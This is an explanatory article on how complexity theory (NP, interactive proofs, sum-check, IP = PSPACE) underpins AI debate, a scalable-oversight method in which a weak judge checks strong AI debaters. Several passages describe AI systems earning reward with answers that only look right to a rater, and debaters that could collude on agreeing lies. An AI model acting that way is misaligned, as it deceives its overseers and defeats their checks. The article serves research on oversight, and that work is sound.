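# Complexity theory, AI debate and value questions: when a convincing explanation shows that an answer is true

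## Checking an answer is easier than finding it

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources, chiefly time and memory, that a computer needs to solve them. Since the 1970s, much of the field has focused on the difference between finding an answer and checking one that someone else supplies. Checking often looks far easier. In 2018, three researchers at OpenAI proposed AI debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. They used theorems from complexity theory about checking answers to argue that the judge could, in principle, be much less capable than the debaters.

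*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a problem of supervision. Developers train many AI systems on human ratings. A person scores the system's answers, and training makes the highly scored kinds more frequent. This works only if the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. The paper sorts tasks by whether people can do them or judge the results. People can do some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are ones people can't do but can still judge. Hardly anyone could work out the motor commands that make a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. For a third group of tasks, people can't judge even a complete answer, because it is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle, so raters reward whatever looks right.

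Length can also make an answer impractical to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, and only human judgment can settle what a passage means. An expert could read all of one draft carefully, but paying experts to do that for every training example would be prohibitively expensive.

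In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had so far learned very little from it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines, and volunteers and specialists certified it in a day with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks a proof step by step. This check was enough to confirm an answer that no one had found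 in more than 160 years, even though no one yet fully understood the proof.

That sort of checking is useful only if the formal statement matches what people meant, a condition that is easy to overlook when it is met. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement written in its formal files. Anthropic's documentation for another of Claude's proofs included a warning about this, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The match was easy to confirm for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already had an agreed formal version to compare it with, but a contract has no such version.

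### Problems as sets, and polynomial time

To make "easier" precise, complexity theorists start with yes-or-no problems. They treat each problem as a set, usually written L, of exactly the inputs whose answer is yes. For example, "Is this list of numbers in ascending order?" becomes the set of all ascending lists, which includes 2, 5, 9 but not 5, 2, 9. Solving the problem means deciding, for any input x, whether x is in L. The restriction to yes-or-no problems is less limiting than it seems, because a short series of yes-or-no questions can pin down a longer answer. Someone who wants a number's smallest factor greater than 1 can ask whether there is one in the lower half of the possible range, then repeat the question on whichever half contains it.

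Complexity theory measures how the number of steps a method takes grows with the length of the input, n. A method runs in polynomial time if that number is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Checking that a list is in order takes one pass, comparing each number with the next, so the steps grow in proportion to the list's length. Trying every combination of n items takes longer than polynomial time, because there are 2ⁿ combinations. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

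P is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for the problems that can feasibly be solved. The fit is imperfect because a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice, while some exponential methods work well on small inputs. Theorists have kept the definition because it does not depend on fine details of the computer, and because a polynomial-time method that calls another polynomial-time method still runs in polynomial time overall.

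### Witnesses and NP

Does 8,051 have a factor greater than 1 and smaller than 90? With pencil and paper the search takes a while. Someone who hears the number 83 can settle it with one division, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap widens quickly with size. For a number of n digits, the division takes roughly n² steps, while trying candidates one after another can take as many as 10 to the power n/2. Cleverer methods of search exist, but by late November 2026 nobody had published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. (The bound of 90 is there for a reason. Whether a number has any factor at all, other than 1 and itself, is a question in P, because there are fast methods that answer it without finding a factor.)

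The number 83 is a witness, a hint that lets its recipient confirm a yes answer quickly. The recipient is the verifier, a method that reads the input x and a proposed witness w and then accepts or rejects. NP is the set of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier V exists such that

x is in L if and only if there is some w, of length polynomial in n, for which V(x, w) = 1.

The definition doesn't restrict where w comes from. It could come from a genius, a lucky guess or a machine with unlimited computing power, and the verifier's work would be the same.

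The definition of NP guarantees short witnesses only for "yes" answers. Take the numbers −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8, and ask whether some of them add up to zero. The witness −3, −2, 5 proves that they do. If the answer were "no", the obvious way to prove it would be to check all 31 possible selections, and with 100 numbers there would be more than 10³⁰. It is an open problem whether "no" answers always have short witnesses too. This matters for the kind of question people might ask an AI system. A short witness can show that a plan meets the budget, but the definition doesn't guarantee one for the claim that no better plan exists.

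Irving and colleagues used these two classes to model supervision. They represented the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the AI system unlimited computing power. If H answers the questions itself and the system learns to copy it, the system learns to solve the problems in P. If the system proposes an answer and H only judges it, the system learns to solve the problems in NP. Like the factor 83, the robot's backflip is easier to check than to produce.

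### PSPACE

For some problems, a single short witness does not seem to be enough. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in a two-player board game that must end within a fixed number of turns. Naming a good opening move doesn't prove that they can, because the opponent may have a reply, and naming an answer to that reply leaves all the other replies open. A complete proof would have to cover every move the opponent might make at every turn, and the number of cases multiplies with each turn.

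A computer can nonetheless settle the question with little memory. It follows one line of play to the end, records who won, steps back a move and tries the next alternative, overwriting what it no longer needs. With ten legal moves at each of fifty turns, there are 10⁵⁰ lines of play, but the computer only needs to store one at a time, or about fifty positions. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues' examples include Go with a limit on the number of turns and the simulation of a physical process over an exponentially long time, provided that a description of the process at any one moment stays short.

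Each class is contained in the next, so P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE. If a problem is in P, a verifier can ignore the witness and solve the problem directly, so the problem is in NP. If a problem is in NP, a machine given enough time can run the verifier on every possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, and that PSPACE contains problems that are not in NP. Nobody has proved either, or even that P differs from PSPACE. P versus NP has been open since the 1970s, but a solution looked less remote in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. These proofs leave P versus NP itself unsettled. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that he had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from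 97% to 95% after the two companies refuted a stronger conjecture, that certain problems in NP need exponential time. The new proofs brought him back to 96%. Much of modern encryption depends on problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check, and there were rumours that AI companies were holding back discoveries that would threaten it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, noted that no AI system had publicly shown that it could break a widely used encryption method.

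Very little in the theory of checking depends on whether P equals PSPACE. If they were equal, the theorems about questioning a stronger party would still be true, but they would lose most of their interest because a polynomial-time verifier could solve all these problems without help.

### Completeness and soundness

In NP, every true claim has at least one witness that the verifier accepts, which is called completeness, and no false claim has one, which is called soundness. Both conditions always hold in a factoring problem. But many useful verifiers toss coins, for instance to choose which part of a long document to inspect, and they meet the conditions only with some probability. A common convention requires the verifier to accept a true claim with probability above 2/3, given the right witness, and a false claim with probability below 1/3, whatever the witness. The exact figures hardly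 matter, provided there is a gap between them. If the verifier runs the test 101 times with fresh coin tosses and goes with the majority, the chance of error falls below one in a thousand.

Soundness has to cover every false claim and every witness offered for it, including whatever a perfectly informed liar would choose after studying the verifier. Suppose a verifier checks whether a list of a million numbers is in ascending order by inspecting ten neighbouring pairs at random. An ordered list always passes, so completeness is perfect. A thoroughly shuffled list fails about 999 times in 1,000, because each pair has an even chance of being the wrong way round. Tests on shuffled lists would therefore make the method look reliable. But if a cheat swaps one pair of neighbours in an ordered list, the list is no longer in order and still passes about 99,999 times in 100,000, so the method is not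 sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this demand into their definition of debate, where the honest side must keep its advantage against an opponent with unlimited computing time. This standard is a natural one for AI training, though it may look excessive for everyday purposes. Training that rewards whatever the rater approves of is in effect a search for answers that get past the rater, and it rewards the false ones that do. When a rater catches the ordinary mistakes of today's systems, that is useful evidence, of roughly the kind that the shuffled lists gave.

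### Oracles

So far the verifier has been an algorithm whose every step someone could write down, but nobody can write down the steps by which an experienced lawyer decides that a clause is fair. Complexity theory can represent such a judgment with an oracle, a black box that answers questions of one kind in a single step. Formally, an oracle is a function O that takes a string of fixed length and returns 0 or 1. A machine M with access to O, written M^O, can write down a query z and read off O(z). Theorists call this computation relative to the oracle.

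Suppose someone claims to have listed twenty cakes in order of how much Maria likes them, from least to most. A machine with no information about Maria's tastes can check the list if it has an oracle that reports, for any two cakes, whether she likes the second at least as much as the first. It needs nineteen queries, as it would to check that twenty numbers are in order. Checking such a list is therefore in P relative to this oracle. Theorists define relative versions of NP and PSPACE in the same way, by giving the machines in the definitions access to the oracle.

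Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent human judgment and other outside feedback, such as a search result or a sensor reading. A problem is in NP relative to that oracle if a person could confirm a proposed solution by making many small judgments about the argument for it. Their contract example is of this type. They also consider a version in which the oracle's replies vary randomly from one query to the next, because people do not always judge the same question the same way.

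An oracle cannot be wrong in this theory, because its replies are part of what defines the problem. If Maria's reported preferences were muddled, the correct list would still be the one that matched them. But some questions, such as whether a bridge will bear a load, have answers that don't depend on human judgment. For these, a theorem about human judgment can guarantee only that an answer matches that judgment, while the person asking wants to know whether the answer is true. For questions about what is good or right, it is much less clear what the correct answer would be apart from human judgment, or whether there is one.

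Irving and colleagues describe their use of complexity theory as an analogy, and one of their own sample questions stretches it. An AI system is given Eve's résumé and asked, "Should we interview Eve?" This is a yes-or-no question, but a capable system could produce a persuasive explanation for either answer. There is no agreed witness, and the verifier is a person with limited time and particular habits of mind, for whom nobody has proved anything like soundness. Under what conditions does an explanation that convinces a limited judge show that its conclusion is true, and can questions of value meet those conditions?

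## How interactive proofs let a weak verifier check a strong prover

When the judge is an algorithm, complexity theorists can say exactly which claims a stronger party can prove to it. In the simplest case, the prover sends one message, called a witness, and the verifier checks it alone. In an interactive proof, the verifier can also ask questions. It tosses coins, can base later questions on the prover's replies, and accepts or rejects within a polynomial number of steps. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced this model in 1985 in their work on proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true. László Babai independently proposed a variant around the same time.

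*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, journal version 1989) sets no limit on the prover's computing power and does not assume that the prover is honest. The verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. Completeness and soundness keep their meaning and usual thresholds, but soundness must now hold whatever the prover says during the conversation. IP, short for interactive polynomial time, is the set of yes-or-no problems that have a proof of this kind.

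Interaction adds nothing if the verifier tosses no coins. Its questions then follow a fixed rule, so the prover can work them all out in advance and hand over the whole conversation as a written witness, as in NP. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, add that the same is true if the verifier tosses coins but must never accept a false claim. Interaction can therefore prove more than a written witness only if the verifier has some chance, however small, of being fooled.

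### Two graphs and a hidden coin toss

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, like a map of airports and direct flights. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and another is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six links, and every point has exactly two links, but no relabelling turns the ring into the triangles. This is easy to see in a drawing, but much harder to see when the graphs have thousands of points and are given as long lists of links.

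The claim that two graphs are isomorphic has a short witness, the relabelling that turns one into the other. If they are not isomorphic, the obvious proof goes through every possible relabelling, and graphs with 30 points have about 2.7 × 10³² of them. When Goldreich and colleagues wrote, nobody knew of a short witness for non-isomorphism that would work for all graphs. They showed that a prover could instead convince a verifier through a conversation.

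The verifier privately tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, randomly shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy is isomorphic to only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, shuffling either graph produces the same distribution of copies, so the copy gives no information about the coin toss, and even a prover with unlimited computing power will be right only half the time. A false claim that the graphs are not isomorphic therefore survives twenty rounds with a probability of about one in a million. The verifier can send all twenty copies in a single message, because the questions don't depend on the answers.

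The same test works for wine. If a friend pours from one of two bottles out of sight and a taster names the right bottle twenty times in a row, that is strong evidence that the wines differ, though not that either is better. Such a proof doesn't explain why the claim is true. The verifier still doesn't know where the graphs differ, and has only seen the prover succeed repeatedly at a task that would have been a matter of luck if the claim were false.

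The coin toss must stay secret, because a prover that saw it could repeat the result. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used a secret coin toss for a problem in number theory, showing that a number y does not leave the same remainder as any square when divided by x. Their verifier picks a random square and, depending on the toss, either multiplies it by y or leaves it alone. The prover then has to say whether the result still leaves the same remainder as a square.

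### Checking a sum one variable at a time

The graph protocol relies on a symmetry that few problems have. The sum-check protocol is far more general. In it, the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g in k variables over all 2ᵏ ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. For large k, the verifier can't add up that many values, but it knows the formula for g and can compute its value at any single point.

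Both parties calculate modulo a prime number p, so they use only the remainder after dividing by p. This keeps the numbers short and gives the verifier a finite set, 0 to p − 1, to draw from at random. Because p is prime, two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, still take the same value at no more than d points, and everything else depends on this property. For d = 1, it means that two different straight lines cross at most once.

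Take g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2y and p = 101. The four values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 2, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 6, so the total is 9. An honest prover who claims 9 begins by adding over y only, leaving x as a variable:

g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + (4x + 2) = 5x + 2.

The prover sends this line to the verifier, who checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. They do, since 2 + 7 = 9. But many other lines would also pass that check, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it into the line, which gives 37. If the line is right, then g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) must be 37, and the verifier checks this claim next. It is the same kind of claim as before, with one variable fewer.

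In the second round the prover sends g(7, y) = 23y + 7. The verifier checks that 7 + 30 = 37 and picks another random number, say 5. At y = 5 the prover's polynomial gives 122, or 21 modulo 101. No variables are left, so the verifier can calculate g(7, 5) = 105 + 7 + 10 = 122 from the formula itself. This is also 21 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 10. If it sent the true line, 5x + 2, the verifier would reject the claim immediately, because 2 + 7 is not 10. So the prover has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 4x + 3. This line agrees with the true one only at x = 1, where both equal 7. If the verifier happens to pick 1, which has a 1 in 101 chance, the prover can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept the false total.

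With probability 100/101 the verifier picks some other number, and the prover must defend a second false claim. If the verifier picks x = 7, for example, the prover's line gives 31, while the true value is 37. The prover must then send a line in y whose values at 0 and 1 add to 31. It might send 17y + 7, which agrees with the true line, 23y + 7, only at y = 0. If the verifier then picks y = 5, the false line gives 92, but the verifier calculates 21 itself, so it rejects.

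A lying prover can win only by getting lucky in the first round or the second, so its total chance is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, just under 2%. By the same reasoning, with k variables and degree at most d in each, the error is at most kd/p. For 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime just above 10²⁰, that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier only reads 100 short polynomials, checks a small addition for each, and evaluates g once.

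Random spot checks failed on the list of a million numbers with one swapped pair because a cheating prover could limit the error to one place. With polynomials it can't, because any false line the prover chooses is wrong on at least 100 of the 101 points. A single random check is therefore very likely to find an error.

### From logic to arithmetic

Logical claims can be turned into claims about sums of polynomials. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "A and B" becomes the product AB, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). The resulting polynomial equals 1 for each setting of the variables that makes the formula true and 0 for every other setting, so its sum over all settings is the number of solutions.

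Interactive proofs give a way to prove that a problem has no solution. Babai (1990), in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, uses a fable to explain why one might want this. King Arthur sets tasks for Merlin, who is all-knowing but untrustworthy. Arthur first asks him to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies, with affection on both sides of every match. Merlin sees that this is impossible and can prove it briefly by showing that 79 of the knights care for only 78 of the ladies between them. Arthur then asks for a seating plan for the Round Table in which every knight gets on with both his neighbours. This is also impossible, but Merlin knows of no short proof, and Arthur imprisons him for failing.

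With sum-check, Merlin could have convinced King Arthur through a conversation that no seating plan works. He would write "this seating plan works" as a formula, turn it into a polynomial whose total counts the working plans, and defend the claim that the total is 0. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, which has to be larger than the greatest possible number of solutions, because otherwise a total of exactly p would look like 0. For a formula of length n with k variables, Babai puts the chance that a false claim is accepted below nk/N, where N is the size of the pool from which the king draws his random numbers. If the formula has 1,000 symbols and 100 variables, and the pool has more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the chance is below 10⁻²⁵.

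Converting a logical formula into a polynomial lets the verifier ask about values other than true and false. For example, no true/false values of x and y satisfy "x or y, and not x, and not y", so the corresponding polynomial, (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y), is 0 whenever x and y are each 0 or 1. At x = 2 and y = 3, where the formula has no meaning, the polynomial equals −2. The verifier's random questions nearly always concern points like this.

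Proving that no better plan exists is the same kind of problem as Merlin's second problem, so it also has an interactive proof if someone can write "better" as a formula, which is easy when "better" means cheaper.

### IP = PSPACE

The first player in a game can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until that player wins under a fixed rule. Logicians write such claims as formulas with quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed in 1973 how to quickly convert any problem in PSPACE into the question of whether a formula of this kind is true. A protocol for these formulas therefore works for every problem in PSPACE.

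The arithmetic version replaces "there is" with a sum over 0 and 1 and "for every" with a product. Under a suitable translation of the rest of the formula, the result is positive if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For example, the polynomial x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they are equal. "For every x there is a y that differs from it" becomes (0 + 1) × (1 + 0) = 1, so it is true. "There is a y that differs from every x" becomes (0 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 0, so it is false.

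As before, the prover sends a polynomial in the outermost variable. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 have the right sum, or the right product if the quantifier is "for every", then substitutes a random number for that variable and moves inwards to the next one.

One problem with products is that each can square the value, so the final number may be too long to write down. Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006), which explains the proof in detail, gives a formula with k variables whose value is 2 to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹. Working modulo a prime solves this, provided the prime doesn't divide the value. A suitable prime of manageable length always exists, and the honest prover begins by announcing one.

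Each product can also double the degree of the polynomial in the earlier variables, so after a hundred products the honest prover's message could have far more coefficients than the verifier could read. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) avoids this by rewriting the formula. After each "for every", it adds a fresh copy of every earlier variable and a condition that the copy equals the original, and the rest of the formula uses only the copies. No variable then passes through more than two products, so the degrees stay low. By Babai's account, the rewritten formula is at most the square of the original's length.

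The converse is easier to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can explore every possible conversation with a given verifier, one branch at a time. It takes the best available reply at each of the prover's turns and the average over the verifier's coin tosses. The result is the highest probability with which any prover could convince the verifier, which determines whether the claim is true. So a conversation with one prover can establish exactly the claims in PSPACE.

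### An unexpected result

For several years, few people thought that interaction would help a verifier much. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) report in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists generally believed IP was only slightly larger than NP, and that claims such as the absence of a seating plan had no interactive proofs. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had supported this belief by constructing an oracle relative to which some claims of that kind have no interactive proofs.

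On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan surprised a few colleagues with an e-mail announcing an interactive proof for the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. To calculate it, you select entries so that each row and column contributes exactly one, multiply them together, and add up the products for all possible selections. The determinant differs only in that some of the products have a minus sign, yet it is easy to compute. The permanent seems hopelessly hard, since it can encode the number of solutions to many kinds of problems, including Arthur's seating plan.

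Nisan's proof used several provers who could not communicate with each other. Fortnow prompted the group in Chicago to turn it into a proof with a single prover, and Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced the result by e-mail on 13 December. Their verifier reduces a claim about one table to claims about smaller tables, combines these into a single claim using a random number, and repeats the process until the table has only one entry. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, later adapted the method to counting the solutions of a formula, which is the form in the worked example. Shamir sent his own e-mail, with the subject line "IP=PSPACE", on 26 December. Babai thought that a dozen people, perhaps a few more, had been racing to prove it first.

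Provers who can't communicate with each other are even more useful. By 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown that two such provers can prove any claim whose witness may be exponentially long. Their verifier questions one prover at length, then puts one of those questions, chosen at random, to the other and checks that the answers match. Both provers are on the same side, unlike the two in a debate.

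The protocol for the permanent also has a use closer to supervising an untrusted machine. It works no matter who answers the verifier's questions, so a computer program of doubtful quality can play the prover. Suppose a program gives a figure for the permanent of some table. The verifier follows the protocol and questions the same program about other tables, and nobody has to read the program or understand how it works. The verifier ends up with either strong evidence that the figure is right or, as Lund and colleagues put it in a corollary, the knowledge that the program goes wrong on some table.

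### What the proof relies on

The honest prover in these protocols needs enormous computing power. To send the first message of a sum-check with 100 variables, it has to add up 2⁹⁹ values for each of at least two settings of the first variable. Using a weaker prover doesn't harm soundness, which holds against every prover, but it does harm completeness. A prover that knew on other grounds that a claim was true, but couldn't do the sums, would have no way to defend it. The verifier would then reject true claims that were too hard to defend along with false ones, and couldn't tell them apart.

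How much power the honest prover needs depends on the problem. In the graph protocol, it only has to recognise isomorphic graphs. Babai listed as an open question whether a prover much weaker than one that can count solutions could prove that a formula has none. A later line of work deals with more modest claims, about computations that run in polynomial time. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, an untrusted prover carries out the computation, and a verifier checks the result in time roughly proportional to the length of the input.

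The prover must also be unable to predict the verifier's random choices. In the graph protocol, the verifier has to keep its coin flip secret for the whole round. In sum-check, the verifier reveals each random number as soon as it chooses it, and the protocol stays sound because the prover has already committed to a polynomial. Secret coins make protocols easier to design, but they don't enlarge the set of problems that have interactive proofs. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any interactive proof with secret coins can be converted into one with public coins by adding two messages.

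The protocol fails if the prover can predict the verifier's questions. Suppose the prover who claims a total of 10 knows beforehand that the verifier will pick 7. It sends 36x + 88. Modulo 101, the values at 0 and 1 are 88 and 23, which add up to 10 as required, and the value at 7 is 37, the same as that of the true line. The claim left to check is now true, and the prover can defend it honestly to the end, so a verifier that always picked 7 would accept the wrong total every time.

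Finally, the verifier needs the whole claim as a formula. For most of a sum-check, it only tests whether the prover's messages agree with one another, and a lying prover can keep them consistent. The verifier catches the lie in the last step, when it calculates g(7, 5) itself. It can do this only because its expression for g makes sense at 7 and 5 as well as at 0 and 1. The oracle for Maria's taste in cakes has no such expression behind it. It gives no answers for inputs that don't correspond to a cake, and nothing ties invented values for those inputs to her real preferences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false for some computations that consult a black box of this kind, which is one reason they turned to competing provers.

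## Debate before a polynomial-time judge decides PSPACE

A second prover with the opposite interest can partly replace the formula that sum-check relies on. Suppose Alice claims that, out of a million cakes, Maria likes the lemon cake best. A verifier that has only an oracle for Maria's tastes would need 999,999 queries to confirm this alone. The verifier can instead ask Bob, who knows Maria's tastes as well as Alice does and gains only if Alice's claim fails, to name a cake that Maria likes more. If such a cake exists, Bob will name it, and a single query will show that Alice is wrong. If the cake he names loses the comparison, Alice is right.

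### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues turned this kind of contest into a training method. Two AI systems see the same question. Each states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to reward whoever said "the most useful true thing". Training rewards winning, and one system can play both sides. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

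The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. If both were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could settle on lies that agree with each other, because nobody can give the training process a definition of honesty. Unlike in a debating competition, nobody assigns the sides, so both debaters may give the same answer and neither is forced to lie. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, and a debater who abandons an argument to start a new one loses.

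The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, so it could hold in some settings and fail in others.

The main example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge can compare two destinations but cannot survey them all, and prefers Bali because it is warmer. If the judge's comparisons are reliable, two statements are enough to find the best destination. If Alice names any other destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so she can win only by naming the best.

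If the judge has overlooked something, the debate needs more statements. For example, Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees that nothing more would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is a poor signal to stop, because the judge felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

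### From one statement to many

To find the most such a game could achieve, Irving and colleagues used their model of supervision, with the algorithm H as the judge and debaters with unlimited computing power. The question q now has a yes-or-no answer. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and H reads the transcript and outputs 1 if Alice wins.

As before, H alone gives P, and H with one statement from Alice gives NP. If Bob may reply, the answer is "yes" if

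there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here x could be a destination and y the alternative that Bob proposes. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves the game up one level.

The hierarchy grew out of Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer's attempt in 1972 to classify the logical formulas that have no shorter equivalent, according to Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005). Suppose Alice claims that a formula has a shorter equivalent. She can write down the shorter formula, but that doesn't seem to be an NP witness, because the judge would have to compare the two formulas on every setting of their variables. If the formulas differ, though, Bob can name a setting where they do, and the judge only has to evaluate both formulas on that setting.

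Nobody has proved that any of these levels differ. If P equalled NP, every level of the hierarchy would equal P, and the judge could settle any debate with a fixed number of statements without the debaters. Irving and colleagues' result covers debates whose number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

In every such game, one debater can force a win. If Alice has no opening that lets her win against every reply, Bob has a winning reply to each of her openings, and the same reasoning applies at every later turn. "Optimal play" means that the debater who can force a win does so.

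### Theorem 1 and its converse

Irving and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves L. Alice can then force a win exactly when the true answer is "yes". Their two-line proof cites a textbook result about formulas with quantifiers, but a direct proof shows more clearly how the debate works.

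Let M be a machine that solves L with polynomial memory. A snapshot of M records everything in its memory and its current point in the program. It takes up m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the question, so there are at most 2ᵐ different snapshots. If M returned to an earlier snapshot, it would loop forever, so it must finish within 2ᵐ steps. Suppose that M wipes its memory before it answers "yes" and then stays in that snapshot, so that there is only one "yes" snapshot.

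Alice therefore claims that M, started on q, will be in the "yes" snapshot after 2ᵐ steps. To defend this, she writes down the snapshot halfway through. Bob says whether he disputes the first half or the second. Alice then gives the snapshot halfway through the disputed half, Bob chooses again, and so on. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks whether M's rules lead from one snapshot to the next.

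If Alice's original claim is true, she can write the true midpoint every time. Both halves are then true, so the judge confirms the last step whichever halves Bob disputes. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she writes, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can dispute a false half each time, and the last step then fails the judge's check. With snapshots of 100 bits, the computation might take 10³⁰ steps, but the debate lasts 100 rounds and its transcript is 10,100 bits long.

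Debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins. It goes through the possible transcripts one at a time and runs H on each. As it backtracks, it marks a position as won for Alice if it is her turn and at least one continuation wins for her, or if it is Bob's turn and every continuation wins for her. It only has to store one transcript, one mark per turn and H's working memory at a time, all of polynomial size. It may have to go through 2 to the power 10,100 transcripts, which PSPACE allows because it limits only memory.

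### A judge for each problem

Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but an arbitrary judge may not make optimal debaters truthful. The judge in the proof has M's rules built in, so it can tell whether one snapshot follows from another. With a judge that always ruled for Alice, optimal play would answer "yes" to every question.

Optimal play before any polynomial-time judge determines whether Alice can win before that judge. By the converse argument, this question is always in PSPACE, but it may not be the question someone wanted answered. One judge could work for every problem in PSPACE if someone first translated each question into a formula with quantifiers, but then they would have to design the translation for each problem. Nobody can design a human judge to fit a question in this way.

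### Counting the primes up to 16

There are six primes from 1 to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice claims there are seven, the judge could test all sixteen numbers, but a debate needs only one test. Alice has to say how many of the seven are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes. They repeat this with the half Bob picked until one number is left, which the judge tests.

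| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's parts add up each time and then tests 15. Since 15 = 3 × 5, Bob wins.

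Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes from 1 to 8, but then Bob would have chosen that range. Her counts must add up to 7 and the true counts add up to 6, so at least one of hers is wrong at every stage. If she had claimed six and divided the total truthfully, every number Bob could have led her to would have passed the test.

Irving and colleagues describe the general version, for all numbers up to 2ⁿ. For n = 64, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ numbers. The best method they knew for counting the primes among them takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square root of that total, about four billion. A debate halves the range 64 times and ends with one primality test. The judge gets a verdict on Alice's figure, but if she loses, the judge doesn't learn the correct figure.

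Sum-check can establish the same kind of count with a single prover. But in the debate, every statement is about ordinary prime numbers, and the judge tosses no coins and, with optimal play, is never wrong.

### Why one path can stand for a whole tree

The full case for a count of the primes up to 16 is a tree with fifteen divisions, each splitting a range in two, and sixteen single numbers at the ends. The judge sees only four of the divisions and one of the numbers. This path is informative about the whole tree because Bob, the opponent, chose it to find a mistake. A path chosen to support the claim would be much weaker evidence. A false claim always has a false part, and Bob follows the false parts down to a single number. So if Bob plays perfectly and that number passes the test, the original count must be true.

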